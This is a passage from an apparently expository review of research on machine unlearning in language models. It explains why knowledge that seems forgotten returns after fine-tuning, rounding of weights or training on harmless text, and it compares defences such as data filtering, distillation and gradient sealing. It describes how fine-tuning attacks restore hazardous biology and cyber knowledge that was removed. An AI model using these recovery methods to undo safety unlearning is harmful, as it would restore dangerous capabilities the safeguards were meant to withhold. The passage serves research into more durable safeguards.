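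The forget loss is the same for this outcome as for one in which both carriers drop to zero, because the total is the same. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, since the contributions in a real network interact and do not all fall at the same rate. The estimates of each neuron's effect are also approximate. But the mechanism would explain how a model can fail every expected question with its knowledge largely intact, and it leads to a testable prediction. In the example, anything that weakened the eight blocking neurons and left the two carriers alone would raise the score from 0 back towards 4.8, without anyone teaching the model the answer again.

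## Why do later changes to the model bring the information back?

Ordinary training can unintentionally weaken those blocking neurons. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they host. When unlearned information comes back during such training, researchers call it relearning. The new data may have taught the model the information again, in which case its return is not evidence about whether the unlearning worked. Or the training may have undone a suppression, in which case the information was still in the model after unlearning.

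To tell these apart, a researcher can train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Suppose an unlearning method has apparently removed the dates of 100 unrelated events, and the researcher then trains the model on the correct dates for 80 of them. Those 80 dates give no clue to the other 20. If the model can now date the 20 as well as it originally could, those dates must still have been in its weights.

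### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a standard test. They start from a definition of removal, using a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has really removed the answer, the weights it leaves behind should be the same whichever year was correct, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

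I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in, because a model that answers them well must contain information about them.

They applied the test to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, the parts covered different groups of subjects so that training on one would teach little about another. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

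The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, at strengths that cost no more than 5 per cent of the accuracy on the retain set. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts, after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same retraining

Retraining the original model as well is a sensible precaution, because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise any model's score. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method. That figure is the lowest result, although people often quote it as typical.

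The ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because it doesn't subtract the 25 per cent that a model could score by guessing. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 52.8 per cent. That is 27.8 points above chance, compared with 35 for the original, so the model has recovered 79 per cent of the knowledge that the test can detect. Most of the information survived by either calculation.

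The need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure. On the event dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that it badly damaged the model, reducing accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent. Retraining still brought back most of the held-out dates.

A fourth set of facts, used as a control, paired random names with random birth years, so knowing some of them would not help a model guess the others. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of these birthdays, its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2 per cent. Retraining by itself therefore teaches a model very little about the held-out facts.

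Deeb and Roger found an exception to the main result when they taught a model the same birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35 per cent, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so its effects are easier to remove, although they tried only one data set of this kind. In TOFU, the model also learns about the invented authors by fine-tuning, so a method that removes this knowledge may still fail on knowledge from the original training, which is what developers usually want to remove.

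A model that fails this test almost certainly still has the information. Passing is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case for the test. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of them and keep the others, so the information had to be intact but selectively hidden. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 per cent on the others. Retraining quickly raised the 35 per cent to 83. It is unclear how closely this artificial case resembles what an unlearning method does by itself. The test is also limited to separate facts. Practising half of a skill such as programming improves the other half too, so neither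 half can serve as an independent check.

### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may have none of the forgotten data. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies "benign relearning", in which the model is further trained on harmless or incomplete text that does not contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark. They then trained it on questions and answers about the same authors, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book. When the unlearning had been brief, the model output the missing book's title more than 70 per cent of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and recovery also declined after about 40 steps of relearning.

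In another experiment, Hu and colleagues unlearned the hazardous material behind WMDP from Zephyr-7B. For relearning, they used general background text that GPT wrote from public articles related to 15 of the test questions. They checked that this text contained no direct answers. GPT-4 then graded the model's written answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
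|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92. In these runs, the unlearning had trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA that takes less compute. Hu and colleagues found unlearning done this way especially easy to reverse. But when gradient ascent changed all the weights, the average still rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

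These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The judge graded how well each response answered the question, so a model that writes garbled text will get a low grade whatever it knows. Hu and colleagues' sample from an unlearned model is garbled. Training on any fluent text could repair the writing, so the rise from about 1 to about 5 reflects recovered fluency as well as recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice test avoids much of this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. The test format also affected the results for RMU. Relearning restored answers to multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences.

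To find out why training on harmless text brings the information back, they tested a much simpler case. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" was repeated, until it had memorised them. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony", so the relearning text never showed "Mark" following "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair again.

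| Relearning steps | Pair trained in once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the link between them. Once "Anthony" became likely again, so did "Mark", and this happened more reliably when the original training had repeated the pair more often. A pair memorised from a single occurrence did not come back.

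Hu and colleagues then varied the relearning text. English lists that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of English women's names did so 20 per cent of the time, and gibberish 9 per cent. They concluded that related text works better. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, even though it contained the name that should have prompted the other. This is hard to explain by subject alone.

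### Subject or sentence form?

Hu and other colleagues later published BLUR, a benchmark of relearning. It ranked training texts by how close their subject was to the forgotten material, and the closest texts brought back the most. In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this result was partly due to the method. BLUR trained for one pass through each text, so longer texts gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and recorded the best score at any point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back roughly as much as passages about Harry himself.

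Their own explanation is sentence form. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words. To measure the likeness of two sentences, they counted the fewest single-character changes d that would turn one into the other:

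similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

The same-form questions averaged 0.45 on this scale and the same-subject questions 0.23. The table shows the share of forgotten names that came back.

| Relearning steps | Same subject | Same form | Retrained reference, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column, the strongest part of the experiment, shows that a model that had never learned about the ten authors could not name them after either kind of training, so the names must have survived unlearning. With only ten authors, however, each name accounts for about ten percentage points, so the difference between 80 and 70 is not meaningful.

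The zeros for the same-subject set are surprising because that text contains the authors' names. One of its pairs even includes the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. But that pair gives the name and asks for the birthplace, whereas the test gives the birthplace and asks for the name. Language models often fail to reverse a fact they learned in one direction. The two sets therefore differ in more than sentence form, because only the same-form set trains the model to identify an author from a description. The effect that Yoon and colleagues attribute to syntax may partly come from the kind of question.

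Their evidence about the mechanism is more direct. They divided each answer into a template, the stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. They compared how unlikely each had become by the ratio

average loss on the template ÷ average loss on the keyword

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so gradient updates were suppressing the stock phrase more than the name. When Yoon and colleagues then supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed the sentence with the right name about 90 per cent of the time, without further training. Training on questions of the same form about other authors would restore the phrase, and the forgotten name could then follow it, just as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

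If this is right, unlearning should last longer when the forget set has no single template to suppress. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set in many ways. With the reworded set, no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning, and supplying the stock phrase no longer brought them back either. Forgetting also took fewer steps and did less damage, with word overlap on the retained authors' answers at 0.41 instead of 0.10. But the relearning questions kept their old wording, so they resembled the forget set less than before (similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22). Relearning questions that matched the new wordings might have brought more names back.

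Two other experiments used knowledge from the original training. The first tested ten questions about Harry Potter. Training on other questions, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", restored the answers well. Training on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages wholly or partly answered five of the ten questions. The second experiment used a review article about ACE, an enzyme that affects blood pressure. Training on copies of the article's sentences, with unrelated words in place of the key terms, restored almost all the forgotten answers after about 24 steps. Training on questions in the form of the test had much less effect, so resemblance to the forgotten text seems to matter more than practice with the test. But the altered sentences still mentioned ACE and described where it is "widely expressed", so they shared the original's subject as well as its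 form.

These results show that fine-tuning data doesn't need to share the forgotten information's subject to bring it back, and that data with the same form can be very effective. They don't establish that form is always the stronger influence, because the experiments never fully separated it from the type of question or from the remaining subject matter. Either way, a company that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' data for a forbidden subject, but it can hardly reject every question that asks for an author's name.

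Yoon and colleagues also compared gradient ascent and NPO with methods that train a model to refuse. The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of same-form training. Gradient ascent and NPO were also vulnerable, but less so. This supports the earlier suspicion that refusal training mainly suppresses the information.

### Training on the retain set alone

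A model can relearn what it has forgotten even when the new training data includes only things it was supposed to remember (the retain data). Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) showed this in image classifiers that had forgotten particular photographs. According to *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026), fine-tuning on the retain data alone reversed the forgetting. A developer might fine-tune a model this way to repair the damage from unlearning.

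Language models behave similarly. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, August 2026) measured relearning on TOFU with a score called extraction strength, roughly the share of a forgotten answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. These are the averages for Llama-3.2 with one billion weights.

| Model | After unlearning | After training on retain data | After training on retain and forget data |
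|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The retrained reference barely changed, even when the training included the forget set. The training was evidently too short to teach these answers to a model that had never learned them. The same training produced large rises in the unlearned models, so they must have started with much of the information.

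Gradient ascent suppressed the answers the model was meant to forget partly by damaging its general ability. Unlearning had reduced the model's general ability score to 0.199. Training on retain data raised it to 0.598 and restored those answers along with the model's other abilities. This can't explain the result for RMU, because its general score was already 0.561 before the extra training, and its extraction strength still nearly quadrupled.

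Recovery from retain data varied. In the three-billion-weight version of the same model, NPO's score rose only from 0.082 to 0.108. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-14B from 58.3 to 47.9 per cent, and training on retain data raised it to 55.2 per cent, recovering about 70 per cent of the loss.

Dehghani and colleagues tried to recover a forgotten class without using any real training data. They took image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class and retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into labels. To make the training data, they generated random activation vectors and had the classifier label them. Vectors with confident labels kept those labels. Those with the least certain labels were relabelled as the forgotten class, on the theory that such vectors lie near the boundaries between classes. The researchers then trained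 the last layer on both groups. For several unlearning methods, this substantially recovered the real forgotten class.

As with the probes in the previous section, a retrained reference can also allow some recovery. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's recovery from that of the unlearned model. Only some unlearning methods allowed more recovery than the reference.

### What makes the change easy to undo?

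Siddiqui and colleagues linked resistance to relearning with the distance between the original and the unlearned weights, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. A model that has moved further plausibly needs more training to return. But the distance doesn't depend on which weights moved, so adding random noise to every weight also produces a large distance, while making the model useless.

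*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) instead examined the direction of the change in a model's activations. Principal component analysis describes data by a series of directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. In Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget text, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

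For each direction, Xiao and colleagues calculated a recovery ratio:

(activation after unlearning − activation after relearning) ÷ (activation after unlearning − activation before unlearning)

A recovery ratio of 1 means relearning has completely reversed the change made by unlearning, and 0 means the change is intact. Unlearning mostly altered the dominant directions, where the recovery ratio was often above 0.9. The ratio was much lower in the minor directions.

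With simplifying assumptions, they derived a formula for this pattern. If σ² is the variance along a direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a positive constant, then

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, the formula gives a recovery of 95 per cent. At the same step, a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3 per cent. It reaches 26 per cent after ten times as many steps and 95 per cent after a hundred times as many. By this formula, minor directions recover more slowly but still recover. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the gradients along minor directions tend to cancel out, so that even unlimited training would not reliably reconstruct them. The formula also assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget data. Sentences of the same form might well do so, which would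 connect this account with Yoon and colleagues' results, but neither group tested the connection.

Xiao and colleagues apply the idea in minor component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average activation and the top few dominant directions before calculating the forget loss, so that the loss acts only on the rest. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead of from the loss. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent. The relearning figures come from Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test.

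| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

By itself, MCU made almost no difference to RMU and only a small one to MLP Breaking. This is disappointing, because the theory suggests that moving the loss to the minor directions should clearly help. It probably didn't because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, changing the loss does not confine the weight updates to those directions. CIR acts on the updates more directly, and with MLP Breaking it lowered accuracy after relearning from 55.8 to 37.2 per cent. Adding MCU then lowered it to 31.6 per cent, not far above guessing. The results fit the idea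 that changes in dominant directions are easy to reverse, but most of the gain with MLP Breaking came from CIR.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of individual weights. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is

(gradient at output i) × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of input j. If an input is active on forgotten text and silent on retain text, xⱼ is zero throughout training on retain data, and that training cannot move the weight. A change made there should last. A change to a weight that ordinary text uses all the time is exposed to every later update.

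They turned this into a score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which needs no relearning attack. For each weight W they calculate two kinds of importance:

forget importance = |W| × (activation on forget text ÷ activation on retain text)

retain importance = |W| × (activation on retain text ÷ activation on forget text)

A weight of 0.5 whose input averages 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text has a forget importance of 2 and a retain importance of 0.125. FRAG measures how closely the pattern of squared weight changes matches forget importance, then subtracts how closely it matches retain importance. A high score means unlearning changed the weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material.

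Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of relearning, compared with −0.36 for distance. A more negative correlation is better because a higher score should go with less relearning. Some of these models came from forget-retain pruning (FRP), a method that Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle, so they repeated the calculation without the FRP models. The correlation was then −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

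The averages for the one-billion-weight model show where this predictive power comes from. The last column shows how much extraction strength rose after training on retain and forget data together.

| Method | Distance moved | FRAG | Rise after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.205 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.318 |
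| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.637 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.113 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.049 |

FRAG separates the two pruning methods, which set chosen weights to zero, from the four that adjust weights by training. It also correctly ranks FRP above selective pruning, while distance gets the order wrong. A higher FRAG should predict less relearning, but among the four training methods it goes with more. Chen and colleagues say that the score distinguishes such methods only coarsely. In the three-billion-weight model, FRAG also failed on a pair that should have been easy to rank. Selective pruning scored 0.941 and NPO 0.002, but selective pruning relearned more (0.257 against 0.198).

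Distance is therefore the weakest of the three explanations. Selective pruning moved that larger model more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, but the extra distance did not make the unlearning more durable. The explanations based on dominant directions and on weight placement are compatible, since both predict that a change will be fragile if later training on other text uses the same parts of the model. No one has yet shown that either can predict which of the common training-based methods will have lasting effects. Xiao and colleagues' intervention worked well only in combination with CIR, and FRAG mostly detects pruning.

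### Recovery by rounding the weights

Information can also come back without any training. Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantising to four bits rounds each weight to the nearest of them.

Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.501 to 0.508. Both round to 0.5, so after quantisation the weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

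*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang et al., 2024) measured how much knowledge returns when an unlearned model's weights are rounded to lower precision. With unlearning methods that include a term to protect other knowledge, models kept an average of 21 per cent of the target knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after quantisation to four bits. Rounding adds no data, so it can't have taught the models anything. In this respect, the result is clearer evidence of suppression than relearning from text. The protective term helps to explain the result, because it discourages large changes to the weights, and rounding can cancel small ones.

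These changes can be very small, judging by the distances that Chen and colleagues published in 2026. Gradient ascent moved the one-billion-weight Llama by an overall distance of 0.875. If that change were spread evenly over its roughly 1.2 billion weights, each would move by about 0.000025. For a group of weights running from −0.08 to 0.08, four-bit values would be about 0.01 apart, or about 400 times as far as each weight would move. This comparison is rough because real changes are uneven and quantisation formats differ.

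Rounding does not cancel every change, though. A weight that moves from 0.549 to 0.556 crosses the midpoint at 0.55, so its rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between the available values, a shift of 0.007 will carry about 7 in every 100 across a midpoint. Each of those will move by a full 0.1, so the average movement is still 0.007. Quantisation replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones whose positions depend on where the weights happened to start. The single-weight example explains how rounding can undo unlearning, but not why so much knowledge returned in practice. That must also depend on how well the unlearning survives when most of its small adjustments vanish and a few become much larger.

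Pruning should be less vulnerable to this failure. A weight pruned from 0.3 to zero will stay at zero on any grid that includes zero, while the original would round to 0.3.

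## Which approaches resist relearning, and what do they cost?

A developer who wants a model to resist relearning may want to stop knowledge the model once had from coming back, or to stop anyone from teaching it the subject at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first aim retrospective unlearning and the second preemptive unlearning in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*.

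The retrained reference has nothing to recover, but it can still learn the subject from a textbook. At best, removal can therefore be expected to make a model relearn the subject as slowly as the reference learns it. A model that learns more slowly than the reference must contain some obstacle to learning.

Many experiments mix the two aims. Deeb and Roger use held-out facts to test only for old knowledge, but most of the tests below fine-tune the model on text about the target subject and measure how far or how fast it improves. If the model never had the knowledge, any improvement is new learning.

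### Leaving the data out

Filtering removes the target material before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They made a list of terms from WMDP's biology forget set and dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase and kept the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

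The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers from the forget set, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training could withstand. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains small added weights to turn the model's activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

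O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that scores each answer separately, without showing the options together.

Filtering caused no visible loss of ability outside biology. The 1 per cent covers only the sorting of documents, so a developer who already has a model must also pay to retrain it. The unfiltered model was weak, scoring about 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology test, so the result may not hold for a much more capable model that can infer more from the remaining text.

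Filtered models can also use hazardous information they are given. They did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. This matters if the model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of methods withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then included the relevant passage with each question.

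### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models they trained had 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

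Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training continued between the ascent steps, which may have repaired the damage to other abilities. The optimiser also had to keep separate running averages of past gradients, which it uses to set its updates, for the two kinds of step. When they shared these averages, the suppression looked stronger at first, but nearly all the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

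To measure resistance to relearning, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted that kind of text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows the results for the largest model size. The second and third columns give the change in loss compared with the unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean more damage.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | PubMed tokens needed |
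|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single medical tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone, compared with three times as much in the smallest model. DETER added one training step in 50 and harmed the model's performance in biology somewhat more than filtering did.

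The absolute numbers are small, however. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. It can't have learned much medicine from that, so the measure probably reflects adjustment to the style and vocabulary of medical papers as well as knowledge. This may also be why filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models with medical questions instead, DETER still did better than ordinary filtering, but by the end it no longer did better than token filtering.

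Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. DETER makes a model learn the subject more slowly than one simply trained without the data, which serves the preemptive aim, but an attacker with a modest collection of papers can still teach it the subject.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to show that a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's outputs on both languages until the outputs barely differed. When they fine-tuned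 both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. But a student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

The ten-neuron example from earlier helps explain the difference. Unlearning left a contribution of 4.8 towards the forgotten answer and cancelled it with −4.8 from other neurons. Distillation transfers only the total of 0. A student with random weights starts without the 4.8, and nothing in its training pushes it to build one and then cancel it. The bilingual model already had the knowledge, so it only had to cancel that knowledge's effect to match the outputs.

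In practice there is no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But a student also learns whatever its teacher's outputs still reveal. In a test that removed multiplication and division, an RMU teacher still got 6.8 per cent of those problems right and had fallen to 62 per cent on addition and subtraction. Its student resisted relearning less than the student of another teacher, which scored 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division and 80 per cent on addition and subtraction.

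Training a student from scratch is expensive. UNDO, a cheaper version, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged copy. The student starts with the weights

(1 − α)·θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. More damage makes the unlearning last longer but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

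Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. It relearned more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. The repair used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. Lee and colleagues blame this shortage for the weaker result, which is plausible, but they have not shown that more training would fix it in a model of this size. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would have little extra work, since it only has to apply unlearning to the large model first.

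### Training against simulated changes

A developer can also anticipate later weight changes while unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, replaces the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

minimise [ max ℓ_f(θ + d) over changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ·ℓ_r(θ)

At each step, the method estimates which small change d to the weights would do most to restore the forgotten answers, then adjusts the weights so that the answers stay forgotten even if d is applied. Each update takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one. The method's weakness is that it is designed for changes of size ρ, and an attacker can move the weights further by training for longer.

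Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM and RepNoise in their small models. RepNoise pushes the activations on forget text towards noise so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Both SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect when relearning continued for 500 steps, while UNDO resisted relearning better.

TAR, short for tamper-attack resistance, simulates whole fine-tuning attacks during training and favours weights that withstand them. This is closer to the real threat, but every simulated attack takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate. Earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

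Gradient sealing is designed to prevent new learning. In the models that Li and colleagues used, many neurons have an activation function whose slope is close to zero when the input is very negative. This slope scales the fine-tuning signal, so a neuron with a very negative input learns little. The method briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which neurons respond. Then, in the original model, it pushes the inputs of those neurons far below zero while training the model to suppress forbidden answers and keep its other abilities.

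The table shows WMDP accuracy for Zephyr-7B after 125 updates of fine-tuning on documents that the defender had not used.

| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| NPO with SAM | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing led by less than a percentage point in both subjects, and SAM made NPO slightly worse. Surprisingly, even plain NPO and RMU held up, although other studies had reversed them easily. The attack was probably too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, fine-tuned an RMU version of the same model for 200 steps at 2.5 times this attack's learning rate and recovered nearly all the biology performance.

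In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested new learning directly by letting an attacker teach models about 20 of TOFU's authors they had never learned about. After five passes through the attacker's questions, the undefended Qwen3.5-9B had an extraction strength of 90.9 out of 100. Gradient sealing reduced this to 45.1 and SAM with NPO to 48.1 when the defender had trained against the same questions. When the defender had used different questions about the same authors, extraction strength with gradient sealing was 92.9, so it gave no protection. Smaller models did somewhat better (12.4 instead of 16.3 for Llama-3.2-1B). A defender who knows exactly which private facts an attacker will teach can slow the learning, but this is much easier than preventing a model from learning a whole subject.

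### Applying the unlearning again

McKinney and colleagues tried to make unlearning more precise. Their method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps that raise the loss on the forget set:

new θ = θ + η·G⁻¹·g

Here g is the gradient of the forget loss, η is the step size, and G is a matrix that estimates how much each change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by the inverse of G makes the step large in directions that barely change those outputs and small in directions that change them a lot. On Zephyr-7B, this update lowered biology accuracy from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent and MMLU from 58.4 to 57.2 per cent.

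In the February 2026 study, none of the three methods tested (K-FADE, RMU and ELM, which steers the model towards harmless text) withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to reverse the unlearning done by RMU and ELM. K-FADE resisted this better, but failed when the text was about biology.

A developer who still controls the weights has a cheap remedy, which is to save the difference that unlearning made and add it back after fine-tuning:

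repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

The repair adds the weight changes from unlearning to the fine-tuned model. If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and the fine-tuned model has 0.52, the repaired model has 0.49. This takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered hazardous biology scores again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE's update, though it recovered only part of the original effect.

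This remedy is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because the company can add the update without knowing what a customer trained on. It is useless once the weights are public, because an attacker can leave the update out.

### Why removal does not guarantee slow relearning

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information completely does not guarantee that relearning will be slow.

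Their example is a model with a single weight, a. The input is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is the same number, and the model outputs a times the input. Suppose the developer releases it with a = 0. It always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. With squared error, the loss is

½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. It had no knowledge of the task, but the input already contained everything it needed, and only one connection was missing. A language model that has never read about a dangerous procedure could be in a similar position if it has a good grasp of the underlying chemistry.

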